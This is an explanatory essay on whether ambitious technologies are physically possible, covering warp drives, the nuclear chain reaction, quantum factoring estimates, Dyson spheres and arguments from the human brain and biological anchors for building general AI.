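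In *The Synge G-Method*, Ellis and Garfinkle (2023) use Newton's law F = ma to show how little we learn from such an answer. You can draw any path for a ball, such as one that spells your name in the air, then calculate the acceleration at each point, multiply by the ball's mass and call the result the force. The path now satisfies Newton's law, but you have learned nothing about whether anything could exert that force. Ellis and Garfinkle accept that the backwards method is useful once physicists add restrictions on causality and on the kinds of energy allowed. Without those restrictions, solutions are very easy to produce. According to *The spacetime geodesy of perfect fluid spheres* (2025), work along these lines on wormholes, warp drives and tractor beams has led to well over 600 articles.

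Alcubierre reported that the wall of his warp bubble would have a negative energy density. He also pointed out that quantum theory permits negative energy in special circumstances, such as the Casimir effect between two metal plates.

But quantum theory also limits negative energy. The more intense it is, the less time it can last. In *The unphysical nature of "Warp Drive"*, Pfenning and Ford (1997) used this limit to calculate that a bubble moving at about the speed of light could have a wall no thicker than roughly 100 Planck lengths, or about 10⁻³³ metres. The total energy is proportional to the square of the bubble's radius divided by the thickness of its wall, so such a thin wall requires an enormous amount. A bubble with a radius of 100 metres would need negative energy equivalent to about ten billion times the mass of the visible universe. Even if the limit didn't apply and the wall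 could be a metre thick, the bubble would still need the equivalent of about a quarter of the Sun's mass.

Later designs required less energy. Chris Van Den Broeck proposed a bubble with a microscopic surface and a large volume inside. *On the (im)possibility of warp bubbles* explains that this reduces the total energy to the equivalent of a star's mass, but that the energy is still unreasonably concentrated and parts of the structure are only a few orders of magnitude larger than the Planck length.

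Other physicists tried to do without negative energy. Erik Lentz announced a faster-than-light design that he said needed none, but *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025) shows that it has regions of negative energy. These are easy to miss because a design passes the usual test only if no observer, moving at any speed, would measure negative energy, and many papers checked only one family of observers. Le (2026), in *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes*, tested four well-known designs for all observers and found violations in every one. For one design, checking only one family of observers would have missed about 73% of the violations in the sampled part of the wall.

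The most publicised attempt abandoned faster-than-light travel. *Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution* (Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues, 2024) describes a shell that coasts below light speed and, by its calculations, needs only positive energy. The shell has an outer radius of 20 metres and 2.365 times the mass of Jupiter, which makes it far denser than ordinary matter and more than 600,000 times as dense as an atomic nucleus. A larger shell with the same ratio of mass to radius could be less dense, but it would need a radius of nearly 90 million kilometres to be only as dense as steel.

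The design also doesn't include a way to accelerate the shell. Fuchs and colleagues considered two. Moving the bubble faster requires negative energy again, and throwing mass out behind it, as a rocket does, quickly requires an untenable amount of mass. Bobrick and Martire (2021), in *Introducing Physical Warp Drives*, had already concluded that every warp drive is a shell of material drifting at some velocity, and therefore needs an engine. Because the Fuchs design needs an engine and can't travel faster than light, it lacks most of what makes warp drives appealing.

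It may not be a solution. Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron argue in *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes* (2026) that the 2024 construction doesn't satisfy Einstein's equations for the matter it is supposed to contain. Le's tests don't settle that dispute. Barzegar and colleagues also note that a wormhole might have always existed, whereas someone has to build a warp drive. A proper proposal should therefore start from a state without a bubble and show how one develops, which almost none of the literature tries to do. After thirty years of papers, it is still unclear whether a useful warp drive is physically possible, and engineers have nothing to start on.

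Alcubierre ended his paper by remarking that a similar trick could probably produce a closed timelike curve, a path through spacetime that returns to its own past. Nobody knows of any, but one could be used to build a very powerful computer. *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) builds on Deutsch's proposal that whatever enters the loop must match what comes out. Suppose you want a number that solves some puzzle. You build a machine that leaves a number unchanged if it is a solution and otherwise adds 1, going back to 0 after the largest. Then you send the machine's output back in time to be its input. A wrong number would come out changed, so the number in the loop must be a solution, even though nobody searched for it. Aaronson and Watrous proved that such computers could quickly solve exactly those problems that an ordinary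 computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Their proof assumes that the loops exist, so it gives no reason to expect one.

### The nuclear chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. He was right about the reactions he knew. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with protons. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, dozens of times the energy of the proton that caused it, but far fewer than one proton in a million split a nucleus, so the beam used much more energy than the reactions released.

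Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*, and it annoyed him. Within days he thought of a way round the problem, using the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and a neutron in a large enough block of material will keep going until a nucleus absorbs it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reactions could multiply without any beam.

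If each reaction causes k more on average, then after n generations there are kⁿ reactions for each one at the start. When k is 2, about 80 generations would use up every atom in a kilogram of uranium. When k is 0.99, the reaction dies out. A growing chain reaction therefore required an element that could bring k above 1, and in 1933 Szilard had no evidence that one existed. No known law ruled out such an element, but the same was true of many reactions that don't happen.

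Because of the idea, he did know what to look for. He filed patents in 1934 and arranged for the British Admiralty to keep the key one secret. He wanted to test the elements systematically but couldn't raise the money. He hoped beryllium would work, partly because of an error in the published atomic masses, and later indium, but neither did. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that there no longer seemed to be any point in maintaining the patent.

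That week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing about 200 million electronvolts. When Szilard heard the news in January, he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

Physicists could have found this out much sooner, because they were splitting uranium nuclei in laboratories for more than four years before anyone recognised it. In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone took her seriously.

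The discovery of fission made a chain reaction seem much more likely. Heavy nuclei contain proportionally more neutrons than medium-sized ones, so the fragments were likely to shed some of the excess. According to Szilard, Fermi still thought early in 1939 that the chance was remote, by which he meant ten per cent. Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

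The count of neutrons per fission changed the odds most. In March and April 1939, teams in Paris and at Columbia University in New York found that each uranium fission released more than one neutron on average. Early estimates ranged from about 2 to 3.5, and the modern figure for the type of uranium that does most of the splitting is about 2.4. Szilard had suggested that an element might have this property, and the experiments showed that uranium did. The number had to be measured because no one could have worked it out from the general idea of a chain reaction.

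It still left a margin that engineers could easily lose. Some neutrons escape, and others disappear into impurities or into the common form of uranium, which usually absorbs them without splitting. A test pile of uranium oxide and graphite at Columbia in 1941 indicated that k would be only 0.87 however large the pile grew. The physicists knew roughly what to fix, and they raised k with purer graphite, better uranium and a better arrangement. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago started a reactor containing about 350 tonnes of graphite and 40 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide. It reached a k of about 1.0006 and produced half a watt.

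The bomb needed either plutonium or the rare isotope uranium-235, in quantities that only large factories could supply. In 1939, Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could separate enough uranium-235 without turning the whole country into a factory. He was right about the cost, but the United States government was willing to spend about $2 billion on something close to what he had described.

### Quantum computing

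In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers. Much of the world's encryption relied on RSA, which is secure only as long as factoring is hard, so it mattered whether such a computer could exist.

The method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, it takes the powers of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing each by 15. The remainders go 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half that period gives 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5, respectively, with 15. For a 617-digit number, the size used in RSA-2048, there is no known way for an ordinary computer to find the period in a reasonable time. A quantum computer can hold a combination of many powers and make the wrong answers cancel out, as waves do, leaving a result that reveals the period.

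Shor's algorithm assumed perfect components. Stray heat or a slightly mistimed pulse can corrupt a quantum bit, or qubit, and measuring the qubit to check for errors destroys the information it holds. In 1996 the physicists Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond called the large-scale quantum computer the computer scientist's dream and the experimenter's nightmare. They had good reason, because if each operation fails once in 1,000 times, the chance of completing a billion operations without an error is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴⁰⁰⁰. Modern versions of Shor's algorithm need billions of operations. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked treatment of the attack on RSA-2048, but it also leaves out circuit noise.

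Shor and others found the answer in 1995 and 1996. They spread the information in one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones, and measured only whether neighbouring qubits agreed, which reveals errors without revealing the data. The threshold theorem then showed that if the error rate per operation is below a certain value, logical errors can be made as rare as you like with a moderate number of extra qubits and operations. Above that value, adding qubits makes logical errors more common.

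The theorem was a possibility proof that rightly changed minds, because many physicists had seriously doubted that reliable quantum computation was possible. It also gave experimenters an error rate to get below. For the surface code, a widely used scheme that arranges qubits in a square grid, this threshold is around 1%. Getting well below it greatly reduces the number of qubits needed. Suppose a 7 × 7 grid fails once in 1,000 rounds and a long computation can tolerate only one failure in 10¹² rounds. If adding two rows and two columns halves the failure rate, the grid has to grow to 67 × 67, which takes about 9,000 qubits, including those used for checking. If each enlargement cuts the failure rate tenfold, a 25 × 25 grid with about 1,250 qubits is enough.

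The theorem has assumptions too, chiefly that errors in different places are mostly independent. Gil Kalai has long argued that noise in real machines will be too correlated for error correction to work at scale. A few others, including the physicist Gerard 't Hooft, have suspected that quantum mechanics will fail before machines reach that scale. Experiments have so far gone against them. In 2024 Google's Willow chip cut its logical error rate by slightly more than half each time the grid grew, first from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 and then to 7 × 7. But the test used a single logical qubit, and breaking RSA takes more than a thousand.

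Meanwhile, theorists have lowered their estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break encryption. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. In 2025 Gidney reduced this to under a million, partly by using an algorithm that needs more operations but only about 1,400 logical qubits, compared with 6,200 for the older one.

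Several much lower figures followed in 2026, for different kinds of hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) discusses Pinnacle, a design that connects each superconducting qubit to ten others. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use single atoms that lasers can move. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, use superconducting circuits in which one of the two main kinds of error is very rare. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, return to the hardware Gidney assumed and make the computation faster.

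| Date of estimate | Physical qubits for RSA-2048 | Running time | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid |
| 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Superconducting grid |
| Early 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Superconducting, with ten connections per qubit |
| March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms |
| October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits that suffer a bit flip about once a century |
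| November 2026 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days | Superconducting grid |

Cain and colleagues could also use 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, but the computation would then take years at best. A machine with fewer qubits isn't always easier to build. Nobody has extensively simulated the error-correcting codes Pinnacle relies on, and *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies* considers half a million qubits on a plain grid a more likely route to a similar attack on elliptic-curve encryption. The October figure assumes bit flips are far rarer than anyone has measured. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the machine would need about 45,000 qubits if bit flips happened about once an hour in each qubit.

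Still, a thousandfold fall in seven years is large, even if it compares different hardware. It came from better algorithms and codes as well as more optimistic assumptions, and it is continuing. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes using language models to find circuits with fewer of the most resource-intensive operations.

Quantum hardware is also getting closer to what these estimates require. When Cain and colleagues wrote in March 2026, the most advanced processors had at most a few hundred qubits. Experimenters had run error-corrected operations on up to about 500 atoms, with error rates about half the threshold. They had also trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array, but had not computed with them. The largest working machines were therefore too small by a factor of about 45 on the October estimate, and by a factor of up to 2,000 on the surface-code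 estimates. No one had yet combined the necessary size, accuracy and speed in a single device. But each of these has a current value and a target, so researchers can track how fast the gap is closing, which has never been possible for warp drives.

### Dyson spheres

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors and use nearly all of the star's light. He had in mind a loose swarm of separate objects, not a solid shell, which would be unstable. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses. Collecting it this way needs no new physics, since solar panels and satellites already exist, but it needs an enormous amount of material. Dyson considered dismantling Jupiter, which would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years.

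Some forecasters cite Dyson spheres as an example of what might follow soon after AI takes over AI research. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho examine such forecasts in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). They quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a fast-growing population of superhuman AIs would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Denain and Ho separate the claim that AIs will rapidly become much more capable than human experts, which they find quite plausible, from the claim that enough such AIs could produce these technologies in a few years. They complain that people have thought carefully about how capable the AIs will be but have barely considered how difficult the technologies are to develop.

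They suggest choosing one precisely defined technology, specifying how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control, and then estimating how long the job would take. They know of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks.

For a Dyson sphere, the doubling time matters more than almost anything else. A sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of about 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, which takes 55 doublings to cover starting from one square kilometre of collectors. If the collectors and the factories that make them doubled every two weeks, the sphere would take about two years to build. If they doubled every two years, it would take 110 years. Both doubling times are compatible with the same physics, and one worked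 out for panels on Earth may not hold for mines on Mercury. Similarly, fruit fly numbers can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply that fast, but Denain and Ho consider this popular comparison weak evidence about what AIs could build.

Calculations of this kind have worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that a rocket's final speed is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. To reach the Earth's escape velocity, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity on the way up, a rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen must start about 13 times as heavy as it finishes. One burning gunpowder would have to start about a million times as heavy. This showed that hydrogen and oxygen might work and gunpowder wouldn't, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Denain and Ho admit that they picked their successes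 and that the failures might look much worse. They also aim only to show that a plausible route exists given enough resources, which is easier than predicting a date.

The nuclear chain reaction suggests that extra intelligence would help with some steps more than others. A cleverer reading of Fermi's 1934 experiments might have led to the discovery of fission four years earlier. Extra intelligence would not have supplied the 350 tonnes of pure graphite used in the first reactor, though it might have led to a design that needed less.

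Denain and Ho answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by considering a billion AIs instead, each as good as the best human experts. If those AIs could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the calculation shows that the expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed, but anyone who expects that can be asked which step the smarter AIs would do differently.

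## The human brain as proof that general intelligence can be built

Forecasts about what superhuman AIs could build assume that a machine can have general intelligence in the first place. The usual argument for this starts from the human brain:

1. The brain is a physical system, and it has general intelligence.
2. Given enough time and memory, a computer can simulate any physical process.
3. So a computer could do whatever a brain does.

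Few scientists dispute the first premise. Damage to particular parts of the brain removes particular abilities, and nobody has found anything acting on neurons that physics doesn't cover. People who believe that thought requires an immaterial soul will reject it. The argument is about abilities, so it leaves open whether the computer would have any experiences.

The second premise is a much bigger claim than it looks.

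### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proposed that a very simple idealised computer, the Turing machine, can do any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. This is the Church-Turing thesis. Turing did not prove the second premise, though people often say he did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, neither the thesis nor anything that Church or Turing proved implies that a computer can simulate a brain. We don't yet know whether a complete neuroscience will need functions that no Turing machine can compute.

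The claim about physics came half a century later, when Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. An ordinary computer can't do this if the world obeys classical physics, because a classical quantity such as a voltage varies continuously, and a computer stores only finitely many digits. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and argued that quantum theory is compatible with this proposal if that machine does the simulating.

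The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is still a conjecture. Deutsch gives it the same status as the conservation of energy: it gains support if every well-tested theory is consistent with it, and a well-tested theory that contradicted it would refute it. Logic doesn't guarantee the principle. We can build calculators only because the laws of physics allow objects whose behaviour matches addition and multiplication, and different laws might have allowed objects that compute things no program can. Physicists also have no tested theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity, so they can't yet check whether such a theory would be consistent with the principle. Penrose expects that it won't be, and thinks the brain uses physical processes that no program can simulate. Few physicists or neuroscientists agree with him.

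The argument from the brain can rest on the weaker premise that a computer can approximate whatever brain activity matters for intelligence. Brains keep working through mild fevers, strong coffee and the constant jostling of their own molecules, so intelligence can't depend on the hundredth decimal place of a voltage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, how closely a computer can approximate a process depends on how the process behaves, how much people know about it and how much computing power they have. The last two conditions are practical, so physics alone can't settle whether even the weaker premise is true.

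Deutsch's principle also sets no limit on the time or memory a simulation could need. To describe 300 particles that each have two possible states, an ordinary computer may have to keep track of 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A brain has vastly more than 300 particles, so simulating it particle by particle may be intractable even though the principle implies that its behaviour is computable.

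### What one brain shows

An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. It has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. So general intelligence can fit inside a skull and use less power than many light bulbs. It doesn't inherently require a power station, although it might if it runs on silicon chips.

The instructions for growing a brain are also short. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, less than many digital films take up. In the 2012 essay published by the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch reasoned that because humans can create explanations and apes can't, the information behind this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concluded that the answer "cannot be all that difficult".

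Even if the genetic instructions for general intelligence are short, they can be very hard to find. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and nobody knows which of those differences produce human general intelligence. The genome is also only part of the design, because it needs a living cell to read it.

Researchers also can't simply work out the brain's design by studying a working one. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple computer chip from the 1970s. They could record everything the chip did and alter any part of it. The methods revealed interesting patterns but didn't explain how the chip processed information, even though its designers fully understood this.

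### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power

Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He asked how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain's performance, where an operation is adding or multiplying two numbers. He consulted more than 30 experts.

The estimate Carlsmith relies on most starts with the synapses. Each one passes a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second, or roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second across the brain. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough.

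Carlsmith also looked for an upper limit on the computation needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must give off a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. He didn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thought there was a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations per second.

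Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain was 10¹⁵ operations per second. In 2020, ten graphics chips could reach that speed for a total of about $100,000, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer was already running at 400 times that speed. But the estimate covered only running such a system, not developing it. Carlsmith stressed that the right software might be very hard to create, and that his estimate didn't imply that AI would match the brain soon.

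### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, tried to estimate the missing quantity, which is the effort needed to find the right software. In machine learning, a computer finds it by training, which means adjusting many numbers, called parameters, until the system performs well. The amount of computing used in training is therefore a rough measure of that effort.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much training a "transformative" AI would take with the methods of 2020. By transformative she meant, roughly, able to raise the world economy's growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She based her estimates on several quantities from biology:

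| Anchor | Median estimate of operations for training | Probability Cotra gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What one human brain does while growing up | 10²⁸, after adjustments | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
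| A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| What all animal brains did over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | No estimate | 10% |

Task length matters because a system whose performance can be judged only after a year needs a year's worth of computing for each piece of feedback.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated that the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumed that 10²¹ of them were alive at any moment, each doing about 10,000 operations per second. That makes 10²⁵ operations per second and 10⁴¹ in total. The Fugaku supercomputer would need about eight million billion years to do that many operations.

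She thought this figure was closer to an upper limit than a best guess. Nothing pushed evolution to use less computation, since the food supply sets the number of worms and luck often decides which animals survive. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play the strategy game StarCraft at a very high level using about 10²³ operations. By these figures, evolution used that many every hundredth of a second.

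In a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole practice of forecasting AGI from biological comparisons. He argued that the computing a task requires depends on the method used, and that AI developers would use neither evolution's method nor the brain's. The brain also runs on 20 watts, he noted, yet nobody would forecast that AGI will arrive when engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts. Forecasts based on biology had already failed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹³ operations per second, and expected a supercomputer to manage it before 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in the early 2000s without becoming intelligent.

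Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were better for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. That is a reasonable defence of the evolution anchor. If 10⁴¹ operations would probably be enough, then the cost is finite, and better methods and cheaper chips can bring it down. But this figure is 10¹⁷ times the raw total for one human lifetime, and almost any forecast fits between them. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later.

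### A lifetime of computing

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with what happened. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second does about 10²⁴ operations by age 30.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained with about a third of the estimated 10²⁴ operations a brain performs in a human lifetime. Google's PaLM passed 10²⁴ in 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, or 20 human lifetimes. GPT-4 could pass a simulated bar exam, write short programs and discuss almost any subject, but it couldn't hold down a job. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, later estimated that GPT-4 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about five minutes, and less often on longer ones.

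Cotra had anticipated a gap of this kind. A baby is born with abilities that evolved, perhaps including a feel for faces, objects and language, and the lifetime total leaves out the evolutionary search that produced them. AI systems also learn less from each piece of experience. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens of text, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. For reasons like these, Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000.

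She then gave the anchor only a 5% probability, partly because she reasoned that if such a modest amount of computing could transform the economy, some rich company would already have paid for it. This argument looks weaker now. Companies were soon spending a hundred times as much on a training run as AlphaStar had cost, and found it worthwhile, so their earlier caution was poor evidence that the money would have been wasted.

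Cotra's figures aren't directly comparable with today's training runs, because training methods have improved too. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 500 in six years. Cotra's 10³¹ for a network that learns from short tasks would become about 2 × 10²⁸, and her adjusted lifetime figure would become about 2 × 10²⁵. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is between the two, at 5 × 10²⁶. Judging by what AI systems can do in 2026, the low end of her table was probably closer to the truth than the high end.

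### Birds and aeroplanes

People often compare the argument from the brain to the argument that birds prove flight is possible. It is a good comparison, partly because we know how the effort to build flying machines turned out.

The human brain was as good a proof in 1950 as it is now that general intelligence can be built, so it doesn't help predict when that will happen. Similarly, Leonardo da Vinci could have argued in 1500 that birds prove heavier-than-air flight is possible, and the argument would have been as sound then as it was in 1903, when the Wright brothers flew.

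A cleverer way to use birds as evidence was to estimate from their evolution how long an aircraft would take to build. A *New York Times* editorial tried this on 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac river. Based on the time nature might need to turn a wingless animal into a flying one, it suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might build a working aircraft in one million to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew ten weeks later.

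The Wright brothers built a wing that could twist after Wilbur watched buzzards twist the tips of their wings to keep their balance. But they couldn't copy a propeller or a petrol engine from birds, or learn from them how much lift each shape of wing produces. They measured lift by testing about 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel.

Aircraft also had to be much heavier than birds. The heaviest flying birds weigh about 20 kilograms, and the Wrights' aircraft weighed about 340 with its pilot. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued at the time that a flying machine's weight grows faster than the area of its wings, so a machine large enough to carry a person might never fly. He was wrong, but the example of birds couldn't have shown that. Similarly, the brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but not that superintelligence is. There is no good reason to think that evolution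 happened to stop at the limit of possible intelligence, but the brain's existence alone doesn't show that it stopped short.

### Whether evolution was lucky

The editorial assumed that evolution's record shows how hard a design is to find. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a reason to doubt this that is specific to intelligence.

That evolution produced human intelligence on Earth is very weak evidence that it was likely to. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one suitable planet in 10³⁰, its inhabitants would look back and find that evolution had produced them in a few hundred million years, just as they would if it evolved on every suitable planet. Nobody lives on the planets where it failed to evolve, so nobody observes those failures from the inside.

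This could greatly raise the evolution anchor. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ operations counts only one attempt, which succeeded. If only one attempt in 10³⁰ succeeds, a programmer who copied evolution should expect to need about 10⁷¹ operations.

Shulman and Bostrom didn't dismiss evolution's record as evidence. How much weight it deserves depends partly on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Some philosophers think that one's existence is evidence for theories that imply many observers, and on that view intelligence probably evolves easily.

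The abilities of other animals also suggest that evolution doesn't need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to flexible problem-solving. Crows make tools, and octopuses, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, solve puzzles. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses, so the selection effect doesn't fully explain octopus intelligence. These animals are less informative about the step from problem-solving to science and language, which only one surviving lineage has taken.

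The selection effect matters only for estimating how much searching evolution needed to produce intelligence. It can't undermine the existence proof, since the brain exists however lucky evolution was. It also doesn't apply to experiments with computers, because people would still have been here to see the result if GPT-4 had failed.

### Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI

Some critics think no search will succeed. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They are materialists and don't claim that the brain breaks the laws of physics. They object that simulating a system requires its equations and its starting state, which nobody can obtain for about 10²⁶ interacting particles that constantly exchange energy and information with their surroundings. Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path that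 one brain might take.

They add an argument about learning from data, which they illustrate with a gamble that the physicist Ole Peters has discussed. You start with £100 and toss a coin repeatedly. Heads multiplies your money by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. Averaged over all possible players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail turn £100 into £90, so a typical player loses about 5% a round and eventually has almost nothing.

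A process like this is called non-ergodic because the average over many cases doesn't match what happens along a single path. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life is non-ergodic in a far messier way. They expect a machine that learns from past examples to fail when something new happens, because it relies on the future resembling those examples.

The objection about equations works against a plan to copy a brain particle by particle, but building intelligence needn't involve copying a brain. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) made this reply to an earlier book by the same authors. He distinguished emulation, which reproduces how a system does something, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results, and simulation is enough for AI. He also thought the book showed at most that AGI is impossible in practice with present mathematics, because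 it didn't prove that no other kind of model could exist.

Rapaport also questioned the book's requirement that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement.

Landgrebe and Smith also concede that the human brain responds suitably to non-ergodic events without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. So at least one physical system copes with an unpredictable world without solving equations for 10²⁶ particles, and evolution produced it without solving them either. To rule out AGI, they need to explain why brains can have this ability but no trained machine ever will.

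Landgrebe and Smith do make the testable prediction that machines will fail on material unlike anything in their training. They are right that many tests of AI have been poor evidence of this. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official answers from memory. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a bad test doesn't show the ability is missing.

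However, a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore strong evidence against the prediction, at least in mathematics. The prediction could still be right about areas where, unlike with proofs, nobody can check the answer.

### Whether silicon would cost too much

A more modest objection is that other materials could in principle do what neurons do, but that building such a system may not be practical. In 2026 the philosopher Chirimuuta introduced the idea of practical medium independence in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*. A system has this property if some formal description accounts for everything the system is known to do, and if people could feasibly carry out that description in a fundamentally different material. A calculator has it because plastic gears could do the same sums as silicon, but Chirimuuta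 argues that the brain does not.

She argues that because neurons use a lot of energy, evolution would have favoured brains that exploit every useful property of their cells, including a great deal of chemistry. Similarly, a person signalling with a forearm sends one bit per position using only "up" and "down", but far more using every angle that a viewer can tell apart. The richer code depends on how arms bend, so it is hard to transfer to a candle. Artificial neural networks copy only a rough version of the electrical signals. A model that included the chemistry might be accurate, but she thinks it would take far too much computing to run at the scale of a brain.

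This is a good reason to doubt that a digital copy of the brain would be efficient, but a weaker reason to doubt that AGI can be built. An albatross also exploits the particular properties of its feathers and muscles, and no engineer can match its efficiency, yet airliners cross oceans by burning much more fuel. Chirimuuta limits the conclusion to "human-like" AGI, which imitates the brain's processes and has consciousness and understanding. She allows that artificial networks may already have an alien form of intelligence.

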